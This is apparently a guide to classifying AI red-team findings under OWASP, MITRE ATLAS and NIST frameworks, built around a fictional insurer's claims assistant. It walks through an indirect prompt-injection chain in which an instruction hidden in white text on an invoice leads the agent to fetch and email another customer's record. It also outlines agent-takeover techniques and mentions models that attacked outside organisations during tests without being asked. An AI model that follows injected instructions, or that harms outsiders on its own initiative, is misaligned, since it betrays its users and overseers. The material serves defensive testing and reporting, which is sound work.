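> Under the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026, version 1.0, we classify this finding primarily as LLM01:2026 Prompt Injection, with LLM03:2026 Excessive Agency as a contributing category. The consequence was LLM02:2026 Sensitive Information Disclosure, which we observed in 12 of 200 attempts. We considered LLM10:2026 Improper Output Handling but rejected it because the email tool worked as designed. Under the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026, we classify the finding as ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack and ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation.

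## How is MITRE ATLAS used to describe an attack?

The OWASP codes classify the invoice attack by risk, but they don't show the order of the attacker's steps. Many red teams therefore add identifiers from MITRE ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. A team can use this catalogue to choose attacks before testing and to describe a successful attack as a sequence of steps afterwards.

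### How ATLAS relates to ATT&CK

ATLAS grew out of MITRE ATT&CK, an older catalogue of how attackers behave in conventional computer networks. When MITRE (2021) launched the ATLAS website, it took 14 of the 16 tactics from ATT&CK. The July 2026 release (2026.07) also has 16 tactics, and MITRE (2026) links 14 of them to counterparts in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access, which means gaining a way to use or inspect a model, and AI Attack Staging, which means preparing an attack on a particular model, for example by practising on a copy.

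Security staff usually know ATT&CK already, and it is the better choice for an attack on ordinary software. If a penetration tester took over the insurer's server through the outdated file converter, ATT&CK could describe the whole break-in. But the boundary between the catalogues is shifting. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20 of ATT&CK, released on 13 October, added techniques that involve AI.

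ATLAS and ATT&CK use similar codes for different things. AML.TA0007 is Defense Evasion in ATLAS, while TA0007 is Discovery in ATT&CK. A report should therefore keep the "AML" prefix and print the name beside the code.

### What the catalogue contains

| Type of entry | Meaning | Number in 2026.07 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactic | An attacker's goal at one stage | 16 | AML.TA0010 Exfiltration |
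| Technique | A way of reaching a goal | 101 | AML.T0051 LLM Prompt Injection |
| Sub-technique | A more specific form of a technique | 77 | AML.T0051.001 Indirect |
| Mitigation | A measure against one or more techniques | 37 | AML.M0029 Human In-the-Loop for AI Agent Actions |

Older descriptions of ATLAS give much lower numbers. The release described in MITRE's *Updates* (2025) had 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques. MITRE added the Lateral Movement tactic (spreading from one system to others) in late October 2025, so pages that say ATLAS lacks it are out of date.

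ATLAS also contains case studies, each with an actor, a target and a date. Some are incidents, such as a campaign that flooded a virus-sharing platform with altered copies of one piece of ransomware. Others are exercises, such as one in which researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks attacked their own company's detector of malicious web traffic. Report writers should check whether a case study is an incident or an exercise before citing it as proof that criminals use an attack.

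Every technique has one or more platform labels. The labels are "predictive AI" for systems that classify or forecast, "generative AI" for systems that produce content, "agentic AI" for systems that act through tools, and "enterprise" for conventional computing. Phishing, for instance, has only the enterprise label.

A maturity label shows how much evidence there is that the technique works. "Feasible" means that it has worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" that it has worked on a realistic system, and "realized" that attackers have used it in a real incident. Of the 178 techniques and sub-techniques, 18 are feasible, 92 demonstrated and 68 realized.

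The labels can lag behind the evidence. Deepfake-Assisted Phishing (AML.T0052.001) is still marked "feasible", although its description cites a fraud that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million.

### Choosing attacks before the test

In July 2026, MITRE added red teaming to the ATLAS list of mitigations as AML.M0035. In that entry, MITRE advises teams to write a threat model, use ATLAS to identify the attacks that fit it, and rank those attacks by likelihood and severity.

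The insurer has to rely mainly on its threat model to select entries, because filtering by label removes few of them. Only nine of the 178 entries apply solely to predictive AI, so removing those leaves 169. One of the nine also seems to be mislabeled. Web Session Cookie (AML.T0091.001) has only the predictive label, but it describes how attackers use stolen logins to reach chat histories and agent control panels.

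Filtering by maturity would be riskier. A team short of time might test only the techniques labeled "realized", because criminals already use them. At the insurer, that team would have skipped indirect prompt injection, which is labeled only "demonstrated", and might have missed the leak. Maturity is a sensible basis for deciding which attacks to try first, but not for leaving any out.

Part of the claims team's plan might look like this (all decisions are invented).

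| Technique | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AML.T0093 Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | Test | Anyone can email the claims mailbox |
| AML.T0070 RAG Poisoning | Test | The assistant searches the policy library |
| AML.T0099 AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning | Test | Staff can alter case notes that the lookup tool returns |
| AML.T0094 Delay Execution of LLM Instructions | Test | An instruction in one email might take effect later in the thread |
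| AML.T0080.000 AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory | Not applicable | The assistant remembers nothing across cases |
| AML.T0020 Training Data Poisoning | Leave out | The insurer cannot authorise an attack on the supplier's data |
| AML.T0034.000 Cost Harvesting: Excessive Queries | Leave out | A flood of requests could affect the supplier's other customers |

The descriptions can also suggest specific tests. The entry for AML.T0093 mentions instructions hidden in images and invoices that software converts to text. A team that read this entry while planning would have added scanned invoices to its test list and discovered before the first day of testing that its test copy couldn't read them.

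Some of these tests may soon be available as ready-made scripts. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes scripts that imitate prompt injection against company chatbots. MITRE developed the scripts with a group of companies and planned to publish them.

### The invoice attack as a chain

After the test, the team reviews its logs and assigns an ATLAS tactic and technique to each step of the attack. The chain below describes the attack in finding CA-01. The events are invented, but the identifiers and names come from ATLAS release 2026.07.

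| Step | Tactic | Technique | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AML.TA0003 Resource Development | AML.T0065 LLM Prompt Crafting | Testers and an attacking model wrote and refined the instruction | Drafts from 5 to 9 October |
| 2 | AML.TA0007 Defense Evasion | AML.T0068 LLM Prompt Obfuscation | They typed it in white on a white page | The file INV-3 |
| 3 | AML.TA0004 Initial Access | AML.T0093 Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | They emailed the invoice to the mailbox | 200 emails |
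| 4 | AML.TA0005 Execution | AML.T0051.001 LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | The model followed the instruction | 60 of 200 attempts |
| 5 | AML.TA0012 Privilege Escalation | AML.T0053 AI Agent Tool Invocation | The model called the lookup tool, which a stranger cannot use | 60 of 200 |
| 6 | AML.TA0009 Collection | AML.T0085.001 Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools | The tool returned another customer's record | 60 of 200 |
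| 7 | AML.TA0010 Exfiltration | AML.T0086 Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | The email tool sent the details to the testers' address | 12 of 200 |
| 8 | AML.TA0011 Impact | AML.T0048.003 External Harms: User Harm | A real customer would lose control of private information | Inferred; the records were fictitious |

The counts in the last column show engineers at which steps the failed attempts stopped. ATLAS has no field for these counts, so the team has to add them.

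A single code would leave out information that engineers need. AML.T0086, for example, covers both a legitimate email tool misused through prompt injection and a malicious tool, such as the poisoned one MITRE describes, which sends the requested message and silently copies in the attacker. The insurer would fix a poisoned tool by replacing it, but that would not stop the attack through the invoice. Steps 3 to 5 show that the tool is genuine and the instruction came from outside.

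Some of the classifications are debatable, and the report should explain the team's choices. Step 4 could also be AML.T0051.002 Triggered, because that covers injections set off by an event, and an arriving email starts the assistant. The team chose Indirect because the instruction arrived inside a document. The Execution label is also debatable, because MITRE defines Execution in terms of malicious code and the invoice contains none. For the loss of the file, the team considered AML.T0057 LLM Data Leakage but preferred AML.T0086 because it identifies the route the data took.

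Steps 5 and 6 describe the same tool call, which gave the attacker a power that strangers lack and also fetched the data. Because one action can receive more than one code, a chain with eight codes is not necessarily more sophisticated than one with five, and counting codes is a poor way to compare attacks.

Listing a step also doesn't prove that the attack needed it. The testers hid the instruction in white text but never sent the same invoice with it in black. The mail reader extracts text of any colour, so hiding the instruction may have made no difference to the assistant. The colour would matter only if a person opened the invoice, and the test excluded the claims handlers.

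The insurer told the testers that an AI system reads the mailbox, but a real criminal would probably have to find this out first. One way, described under Active Scanning (AML.T0006), is to email a company's service address and look for signs of an AI agent in the reply. The report should list this step as untested, so that readers don't assume the testers' eight steps are all an attacker has to do.

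### The OpenClaw investigation

MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can make decisions and complete tasks without constant human supervision, is a useful model for writing such chains. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how the analysts matched behaviour in several incidents to ATLAS tactics and techniques, then drew the steps as a flow diagram. They used the diagram to identify chokepoints, techniques that attackers rely on.

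Six entries in the July 2026 file date from 30 January, ten days before the announcement, and they probably came out of this work. Together with other entries, they show several ways to take over an agent:

- A user clicks a malicious link (AML.T0011.003), and the agent accepts the connection because it doesn't check which website made it. The attacker then changes the agent's settings to switch off confirmations (AML.T0081) and runs tools outside the sandbox (AML.T0105).
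- The agent calls a poisoned tool (AML.T0011.002), which someone may have published in a public collection of add-ons.
- An injected instruction makes the agent fetch and carry out the attacker's commands (AML.T0108).

These attacks start differently, but all depend on what the agent's tools can do. Restricting the tools could therefore limit the damage from all three, while a warning about suspicious links would help only with the first.

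The insurer can look for chokepoints in the same way. Suppose a criminal takes over a claims handler's account (AML.T0012 Valid Accounts) and plants the instruction in a case note instead of an invoice. Steps 1 to 3 change, but the file still has to leave through the email tool. Requiring staff to approve emails to unfamiliar addresses would stop both attacks at step 7, whereas a better attachment filter would stop only the attack that uses the invoice.

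A chokepoint protects only against the attack chains the team has drawn. A hidden instruction could also make the assistant promise payment to a garage whose address is already in the customer's record. That attack would not reach the approval step, so the insurer would need another defence.

### Matching repairs to the chain

Once the team knows which steps to block, it can look up mitigations for them in ATLAS, which lists staff approval as AML.M0029. MITRE acknowledges that approvals slow work down and suggests requiring more of them for actions with serious consequences. The insurer, for example, could require approval for emails to unfamiliar addresses and let routine replies go out automatically.

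AML.M0030 recommends restricting tools once untrusted text enters the model's input. The claims assistant reads strangers' emails all day, so banning all tool use would stop it from working. The insurer could instead restrict only the riskiest actions, such as opening a record that doesn't belong to the sender. AML.M0033 recommends checking what goes into and comes out of each tool, using software outside the agent. At the insurer, this check could block any email that contains one customer's details and is addressed to someone else.

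None of the 37 mitigations has a maturity label, so a mitigation code in a report identifies the type of repair but is not evidence that the repair works.

### What ATLAS describes poorly

ATLAS techniques describe what an adversary does, so none applies when the assistant, without being attacked, wrongly tells customers that their policies exclude flood damage. External Harms (AML.T0048) includes financial harm, but only harm that an adversary causes by abusing access to a system. The claims team should write "no ATLAS technique; no adversary" for the flood finding and rely on its OWASP category, Misinformation.

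The summer 2026 incidents, in which models attacked real organisations during tests, fit ATLAS only partly. The Malicious Package technique (AML.T0011.001) matches the harmful software that one of Anthropic's models published. But a reader who saw only the technique ID would assume that a criminal was responsible, so the report would need a note explaining that nobody had asked the model to target outsiders.

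ATLAS also doesn't fit well when nobody has exploited a weakness. In finding CA-02, the lookup tool returns any record to any request. This describes the system rather than an attacker's action, so the closest entry is a mitigation, AML.M0026 Privileged AI Agent Permissions Configuration, which the team can record as missing at the insurer. If the team uses the code for tool invocation instead, CA-02 will look like a second successful attack.

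### Why the release matters

Cunningham and Dotter reported in May 2026 that ATLAS had moved to monthly releases, so two reports written a few months apart may use different versions. MITRE created the entry for AML.T0093, step 3 of the chain, on 29 October 2025, so a report written a month earlier could not have used that code for the same attack.

Names and numbers change as well. AML.T0020 is now Training Data Poisoning, but another entry in the July 2026 file still uses the old name, "Poison Training Data". The file has no AML.T0104, so a reader who finds that code in a report needs to know which release the team used.

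The file also contains mistakes. For example, the entry on using stolen session cookies cites AML.T0103 for how attackers steal them, but that code belongs to Deploy AI Agent. The correct code is AML.T0113. Teams should look up each code in its own entry rather than copy it from a link elsewhere in the file.

ATT&CK is updated separately from ATLAS, so their tactics can differ. On 28 April 2026, ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic was split into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). ATLAS 2026.07 still uses the old name. If the insurer's security staff want to add step 2 to their ATT&CK records, they have to choose one of the new tactics. Stealth fits best because hidden text is a form of concealment. Switching off the filter would belong under Defense Impairment.

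Version 20 of ATT&CK also came out in the middle of the claims test. The team should choose one release of each catalogue when it writes the plan, use it to the end, and print both release numbers beside the chain. The release number is safer than the date at the top of the ATLAS file, which is 27 May 2026 even though MITRE changed many entries on 31 July.

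## How does a red team report fit the NIST AI Risk Management Framework?

The OWASP and ATLAS codes describe the attack, while the NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) covers what the insurer should know about its AI systems, what it should measure, and how it should decide what to do about the risks.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) consists of outcomes for an organisation to work towards, so a red team report cannot itself be "NIST compliant", although suppliers sometimes use the phrase. The claims report can supply evidence that the insurer has achieved some of the outcomes, such as evaluating the assistant's security, but it has little bearing on others, such as training staff. NIST intended the framework to be voluntary and to suit organisations of any size in any sector, so it doesn't specify how many attacks to run or what success rate is acceptable.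 Some laws refer to the framework, but NIST does not certify anyone against it.

### The four functions

The framework groups its outcomes into four functions, which divide into 19 categories and 72 subcategories.

| Function | What the organisation does | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, responsibilities and working habits | 6 | 19 |
| Map | Establishes what a system is for and whom it could harm | 5 | 18 |
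| Measure | Tests and tracks the risks | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Decides what to do about the risks, and does it | 4 | 13 |

MEASURE 2.7 is the seventh subcategory in the second category of the Measure function. The numbers do not indicate priority.

Govern applies to all of an organisation's work on AI risk, while Map, Measure and Manage can apply to a single system. A report on one assistant is therefore better evidence for those three functions than for Govern.

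### Which version to cite

Version 1.0, released on 26 January 2023, is still the version to cite. NIST (2026) published a draft successor for public comment on 9 December 2026. The picture with the announcement shows the same four functions, but the numbering and wording could change before the final version.

The draft is titled "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0". SI stands for "super intelligence", which US agencies now use in place of "artificial intelligence" because of an executive order of 29 September 2026. *AI by any other name?* (Dickey) notes that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies still use the old term. A report should give each document's title as printed and explain once that "SI" in NIST's documents means AI.

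Some websites announced version 2.0 of the framework months too early. AI Security Wire's *NIST Publishes AI RMF 2.0 with New Guidance on Adversarial Machine Learning* describes a finished document, and CallSphere's *NIST AI RMF 2.0 update* dates a draft to 8 April 2026. In August, NIST's site still described the revision as in progress. CallSphere's error may have come from a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile, which NIST released on 7 April. Report writers should check the version on NIST's site, because citing guidance that doesn't exist would make a client doubt the other citations.

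The revision may also affect how teams classify some findings. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Version 1.0 covers fairness and harmful bias in MEASURE 2.11, so a team that maps a bias finding there should check the entry again when the final version appears.

### Which parts of the report serve as evidence

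The table paraphrases the subcategories of version 1.0 that a red team report supports most directly.

| Subcategory | Outcome | Evidence in the report |
|---|---|---|
| MAP 1.1 | The organisation understands and documents the system's purpose, users and setting | Target, scope and threat model |
| MAP 5.1 | It documents how likely and how large each impact is | Success rates and severity ratings |
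| MEASURE 1.1 | It chooses measures for the most significant risks first, and documents what it will not or cannot measure | Method, coverage table and limitations |
| MEASURE 1.3 | It involves independent assessors, or internal experts who were not front-line developers, in regular assessments | Note on the testers |
| MEASURE 2.6 | It regularly evaluates safety risks and shows that the system is safe, can fail safely and stays within its risk tolerance | Results, findings and retest |
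| MEASURE 2.7 | It evaluates and documents security and resilience | Results and findings |
| MANAGE 1.3 | It plans and documents responses to high-priority risks | Proposed remedies, owners and status |
| MANAGE 1.4 | It documents the risks that remain for users and for buyers of the system | Limitations, retest and accepted findings |
| GOVERN 4.3 | It has practices for testing, identifying incidents and sharing information | Rules of engagement and record of urgent findings |

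#### Map

The threat model may be the insurer's first written record that strangers can email the assistant. If so, the insurer should copy that fact into its own description of the system, because MAP 1.1 concerns what the organisation knows, and the testers will leave.

The invoice's 6% success rate is only part of the likelihood estimate in MAP 5.1. It measures how often an email works once a criminal has sent it, so the insurer also needs to estimate how often criminals will try. Suppose its fraud staff expect one attacker every ten years, who sends 20 invoices. With a 71% chance of a leak per attacker, the chance of a leak is about 7% a year. The staff's estimate might be badly wrong, so the report should keep it separate from the measured rate.

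#### Measure

MEASURE 1.1 distinguishes risks that an organisation *will not* measure from those it *cannot*. The coverage table includes offensive replies, which the claims team chose not to measure, and the supplier's training data, which it could not measure. The insurer can pay to have offensive replies tested, but it would need the supplier's cooperation to test the training data.

Some claims cannot be tested even with full access. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a standard on evaluating AI, says that evaluators cannot turn every objective into testable criteria, and that some characteristics of systems based on language models are probably impossible to establish with certainty. "The assistant never misleads a customer" is one such claim. The red team report can state how many replies to 300 questions were misleading, and should list the broader claim as something it cannot establish.

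For MEASURE 1.3, the note on the testers should state who employed them, who chose the scope and whether any of them had worked on the assistant. An outside firm is independent of the developers but depends on the insurer for its fee and access. The subcategory also calls for consulting domain experts, users and affected communities where the organisation's risk tolerance makes this necessary. The insurer kept its claims handlers out of the test, and the report should mention that here as well as in the scope table.

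A red team report can support MEASURE 2.7 even if every attack succeeded, because the outcome is that the organisation evaluated the system's security and documented the result. An auditor who sees a tick beside MEASURE 2.7 therefore knows that the evaluation took place, but has to read the findings to learn how the system performed. The claims report gives only partial support because security includes keeping a service available, and the team chose not to flood the assistant with requests.

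MEASURE 2.6 is much harder to satisfy because it requires the organisation to show that the system is safe, and failed attacks are weak evidence of that. The 48 invoice attempts that stopped after the record lookup do not establish that the assistant failed safely, because nobody knows what stopped them. Whatever did may disappear with the next software update.

Both this subcategory and MEASURE 1.3 call for regular work, so a single report shows only that the insurer did it once.

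#### Manage and Govern

The testers' proposed remedy becomes evidence for MANAGE 1.3 only when someone at the insurer adopts it or chooses another response. The framework gives four options: mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting the risk. The insurer could mitigate the leak by having staff approve emails to unfamiliar addresses, or avoid it by removing the email tool. It could transfer some of the cost to another company through a contract or an insurance policy, though customers would still lose their privacy. If it accepts the risk, the report should record who made that decision and why.

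In MANAGE 1.4, the framework defines residual risk as the sum of all unmitigated risks. These risks can't literally be added up, because a 6% leak rate and a 2% rate of wrong answers measure different things. The insurer should list every open or accepted finding, along with the important gaps in testing. Repaired findings should stay on the list too, because a retest without leaks can't rule out a low leak rate.

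GOVERN 4.3 concerns standing practices. The claims testers phoned the duty security manager on the day the attack first succeeded, so the reporting route worked once. The call isn't evidence that the insurer could identify a real leak, because the test excluded the staff who would have to notice one.

Sharing information with other companies is harder, and guidance is still developing. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than 400 people in May 2026. It lists sharing information about incidents and clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users among future work. Until such guidance exists, the insurer and its model supplier should agree on who tells whom about a successful attack.

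### The Generative AI Profile

A profile applies the framework to a particular setting or technology. On 26 July 2024, NIST released one for generative AI, known as NIST AI 600-1. It describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse and suggests actions under many of the framework's subcategories.

Each action has a code that extends its subcategory's number. For example, MS-2.7-007, under MEASURE 2.7, recommends red teaming to assess resistance to prompt injection and other attacks. MS-2.10-001, under the privacy subcategory, recommends red teaming for leaks of personal or confidential information. Both fit the invoice attack and are more specific than their subcategories.

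An appendix to the profile discusses who should do the red teaming and describes four arrangements:

- Members of the public test a system that they might use. This tends to work better with large groups.
- Experts test it for risks in their own field, such as medicine or cybersecurity.
- Experts and the public work together, for instance with experts checking or changing the prompts that others write.
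- People work with a generative AI system, which can cost less than using people alone and may uncover different harms.

The claims team combined security experts with an attacking model, a sensible choice for testing hidden instructions in PDFs, which few policyholders would think of trying. A group of policyholders might be better at finding misleading answers about flood cover, because they would ask about it as customers do. NIST also recommends teams with varied backgrounds, expertise in the field and knowledge of the social setting where people will use the system.

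MS-1.3-003 recommends checking that the people who carry out such exercises are not directly involved in developing the same model. The insurer should apply this rule to the whole target system. The insurer rents its model, so none of its engineers developed it, and a literal reading would let the person who wrote the system prompt test the assistant.

NIST advises organisations to analyse red teaming results further before using them in decisions. In the claims report, this means confirming which scanner flags are real, separating observed harm from inferred harm and adding the cost to the business.

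The profile's age limits its usefulness for the claims assistant. Its discussion of red teaming mostly covers tests before release, and it has little about agents that act through tools. The insurer can use it to explain why it commissioned a red team and how it chose the testers. The newer OWASP and ATLAS material is more useful for the attacks themselves.

### The attack taxonomy

NIST AI 100-2, whose current edition dates from March 2025, is a taxonomy and glossary of attacks on machine learning and defences against them. It helps a team describe an attack but has little to do with how an organisation manages risk. Its number is easy to confuse with that of NIST AI 100-1, which is the framework itself.

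The taxonomy sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The invoice attack targets a deployed generative system, and the attacker's goal is to compromise privacy. The attacker needs control of a document the model reads, but no knowledge of the model's internals. The taxonomy lists this type of attack as NISTAML.015, Indirect Prompt Injection.

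That code largely duplicates LLM01 and AML.T0051.001, so most reports can omit it. The taxonomy's headings are more useful because a team that fills them in for every attack will record how much the attacker has to know. Neither the OWASP code nor the ATLAS chain has a field for this.

A draft of the new edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) appeared on 9 November under a new number, SP 2400-102, with comments due by 18 December. According to NIST, it focuses on attacks on agents and indexes them separately so that they can be cited precisely. It may therefore suit the claims assistant better than the 2025 edition. The insurer should wait for the final version before adding its codes to permanent records.

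### Drafts that affect how a report is written

NIST is also working on guidance about evaluation and documentation, and some of it is already useful to report writers. The 2025 outline distinguishes testing, which follows a strictly specified, repeatable procedure to measure a system's characteristics, from evaluation, which is the wider activity of judging a system against documented criteria. By these definitions, the run of 200 emails on 19 October was testing, but the week the team spent developing its invoices was not.

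People use "red teaming" inconsistently, as NIST also notes in the outline, so a report should define the term even for specialists. NIST warns that evaluation results hold for a limited time and that many are only probabilistic, which recipients need to understand. Many managers read only the summary, so it should include the test date and the range of 3.5% to 10.2% next to the 6%.

The outline is meant to lead to what NIST calls a "zero draft", a proposal that it hands to a standards body. At the end of July 2026, NIST still listed only the outline for this topic. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026) reports that NIST had published a full draft on documentation, with templates for describing models and datasets to the public. The templates are not for red team reports, but if the insurer's supplier adopts them, testers can more easily fill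 in the model's entry in the target table and compare it with other suppliers' entries.

NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026) describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Such an assessment combines data from several exercises, which could include a red team test. The claims report would be easier to use in one if it gave the number of attempts and successes for each attack, because an overall verdict such as "high risk" can't be combined with other measurements.

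### Mapping the invoice finding

The mapping for CA-01 needs to show how much of each outcome the evidence supports, because a bare list of codes would suggest that the insurer had achieved every outcome listed. All entries below are invented except the subcategory numbers, which come from version 1.0 of the framework.

| Subcategory | Evidence from CA-01 | What the insurer still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
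| MAP 5.1 | 12 leaks in 200 emails; critical rating | An estimate of how often criminals will try |
| MEASURE 2.7 | Logged attacks with the filter on | Tests of availability, and new tests after changes |
| MEASURE 2.10, on privacy risk | A fictitious claim file reached an outside address | An assessment of the harm to real customers |
| MANAGE 1.3 | A proposed approval step and a named owner | A decision, a budget and a deadline |
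| MANAGE 1.4 | None, because there has been no retest | A statement of the risk that remains after the repair |
| GOVERN 4.3 | The phone call of 7 October | A standing procedure for identifying and reporting leaks |

The team left out MEASURE 2.6, which covers safety. The framework defines a safe system as one that does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment, and most leaked claim files would not do so. But a file could endanger a customer who had fled a violent partner if it revealed their new address. If its real records contain such details, the insurer should add MEASURE 2.6 and treat the leak as a safety risk too.

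CA-02, the lookup tool that returns any record to any request, also belongs under MEASURE 2.7. The team can add MAP 4.2, which covers documenting the internal controls on each component, because the missing access check is a gap in those controls.

The wrong answers about flood cover belong under MEASURE 2.5, which concerns whether a system is valid and reliable. The Generative AI Profile calls the matching risk confabulation, meaning false content that a model presents with confidence. That label fits if the model invented the exclusion. If the search function fetched the wrong policy and the model repeated it accurately, the finding still belongs under MEASURE 2.5, but the confabulation label doesn't apply.

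## Does a framework mapping show that testing was thorough?

Finding CA-01 now has 19 codes: five from OWASP's two Top 10 lists, eight techniques from ATLAS and six subcategories from NIST. All 19 describe the same attack, which used a single doctored invoice. They show readers where the attack fits in each framework, but they aren't evidence that the team looked hard for anything else.

### From a full table to a covered system

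Suppose another testing firm gives the insurer a table with all ten OWASP categories and a tick beside each one. A busy manager is likely to reason as follows:

- Every category has a tick beside it.
- The firm therefore tested every category.
- The assistant is therefore covered.

A tick for "tested" can stand for a single attempt. If the firm had emailed the claims team's invoice ten times, it would still have had a 54% chance of seeing no leak, but the mapping would show the same tick for ten emails as for 200. The claims team could also have ticked the row for LLM05:2026 Data and Model Poisoning based on the one document it altered in the policy library.

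Some categories are also too broad for one kind of test to cover. The claims team sent 500 emails with hidden instructions, but every attachment was an English PDF with readable text. A reader who sees only the code LLM01:2026 can't tell that the team didn't try images or audio.

Codes attached to findings are even weaker evidence, because findings cluster where testers looked. The claims team spent much of its time on email attachments, so a count of its successful attacks by category would put prompt injection first even if the assistant had a worse weakness elsewhere. Blank rows are ambiguous too. If no finding has the code for poisoning, the team may have tried a hundred altered documents without success, or it may not have tried any.

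Even thorough tests in all ten OWASP categories would not fully cover the assistant. An injected instruction can arrive through the mailbox, a case note or the policy library, and all three routes fall under the same OWASP code. Some harms, such as ruder replies to customers with foreign names, have no OWASP category.

A broader list reduces that last problem. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) divides AI risks into nine domains, including bias and unreliable output, and fits all 133 incidents it examined into them. This makes the taxonomy useful for classifying findings, but a team could adopt all nine domains without running any tests.

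### Why teams should map findings anyway

Without a mapping, someone has to translate each finding for the people who manage compliance. In *Advancing AI Red Teaming*, an article from the security company HackerOne, Gautam describes this as slow, error-prone spreadsheet work that each organisation does inconsistently. With shared codes, the insurer can send every finding marked Excessive Agency to the engineers who control the assistant's permissions. An auditor who starts from MEASURE 2.7 can follow the reference to CA-01 and then to the log of 200 emails.

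Codes also help the insurer compare reports over time, if it checks which edition of the OWASP list each report uses. OWASP renumbers the list between editions. The insurer should also compare the amount of testing. Five prompt injection findings in 2027 after one in 2026 could mean that the assistant got worse or that the second team had twice as long to test it.

A mapping can reveal omissions if the team maps its planned tests before testing begins. The claims team's coverage table has no row for attempts to extract the system prompt. If the team had gone through the OWASP list while planning, it would have found that it had no test for LLM08:2026 Hidden Context Exposure. An empty row in such a plan is more informative than a filled one, because it means the team plans no tests for that category, while a filled row means only that the team plans to test some of it.

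### How people make crosswalks

Most teams don't work out every link between frameworks themselves. They start from a crosswalk, and the 2026 OWASP list contains one in Appendix A. According to Invicti, this appendix replaces the separate links under each entry of the 2025 edition and maps the ten risks to nine frameworks:

- from MITRE: ATLAS, ATT&CK and CWE, a catalogue of types of software weakness
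- from NIST: the AI RMF and its Generative AI Profile
- from OWASP: the agentic Top 10, a list of data security risks and AIVSS
- from the Cloud Security Alliance: the AI Controls Matrix.

OWASP pinned the version of each framework, so a reader can look up a code in the release it came from. The links will still go out of date, because ATLAS has monthly releases. A row for prompt injection also has to cover every kind of prompt injection, so the claims team can take candidate codes from it but must check each one against its own log.

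OWASP's much larger *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including the EU AI Act. A control is a safeguard or procedure, such as restricting who can open a record. The crosswalk can help the insurer find controls relevant to prompt injection, but it doesn't show whether the insurer has those controls or whether they work.

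The crosswalk's web tool makes these questions easy to confuse. In *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, Guilherme Junior invites users of an earlier version to "score your coverage in 60 seconds" by selecting the frameworks they already follow. Users can then upload evidence to raise their status. The highest status, "Tool-Validated", requires evidence for at least 20 of that version's 41 entries, so a company could reach it with no evidence for the other 21. Compliance reports count as evidence alongside the results of attack tools, so the evidence for some of the 20 may not involve an attack.

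The crosswalk also changes. Guilherme Junior's version covered 20 frameworks, including the EU AI Act. OWASP's *GenAI Data Security Initiative* describes a version that covered 21 frameworks but does not list the Act among them. A report that cites "the OWASP crosswalk" without a version could mean either of these or the current one.

### How much judgement goes into a link

Hamer, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Your ATs to Ts*, show how uncertain such links are. They wanted to connect attack techniques in ATT&CK to tasks that protect a company's software suppliers, and tried four methods:

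- following existing crosswalks from one framework to the next
- asking a language model about each pair
- matching the defences that ATT&CK already lists to the tasks
- reading 106 reports on three real attacks.

The methods produced 4,458 different candidate links. Agreement between them was only 0.1, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Hamer and colleagues kept the 251 links that at least three methods found. Some disagreement was predictable because the methods drew on different material, but a crosswalk built with only one method would have looked very different from one built with another.

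People can agree much more closely when they read the same definitions. For a later version, two researchers independently judged 437 of the remaining candidates and reached a kappa of 0.85. They and a third author accepted only 79, though at least two methods had suggested each of the 437, which suggests that plausible links still need to be checked.

Following a chain of crosswalks is especially risky. *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) examines a tool that looks up a published software flaw's type of weakness, then the attack patterns linked to that type, then the ATT&CK techniques linked to those patterns. In the tool's 2024 data, 88% of 39,156 flaws received at least one technique, and half of those received eight or more. One technique, which exploits the order in which a computer searches folders for programs, appeared on 53% of them, an implausibly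 large share for real attacks.

This happens because a general category has many links, and the number can multiply at each step. One flaw that let attackers run code in a visitor's browser led to 48 attack patterns, and through them to unrelated techniques. The same could happen with the invoice. If a crosswalk linked prompt injection to six techniques and each technique to four controls, CA-01 could gain 24 control codes without anyone opening the log. This careless mapping would make the report look more thorough.

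Handmade crosswalks contain mistakes too. *Metadata Mappings* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), expands NIST's abbreviation "MS" as Manage, although it stands for Measure. It also links a control on access and authentication to MS-2.11, which covers fairness and bias. A team that copied this link could report authentication tests as evidence on fairness.

CoSAI's document includes a column of reasons, which lets a reader spot the error. It also warns that the mappings involve judgement and that the frameworks' publishers have not endorsed them. Four of the risks it maps had no direct match in ATLAS, because they concern policy or compliance more than attacks. CoSAI left uncertain fields empty, which is better than filling them with the nearest code.

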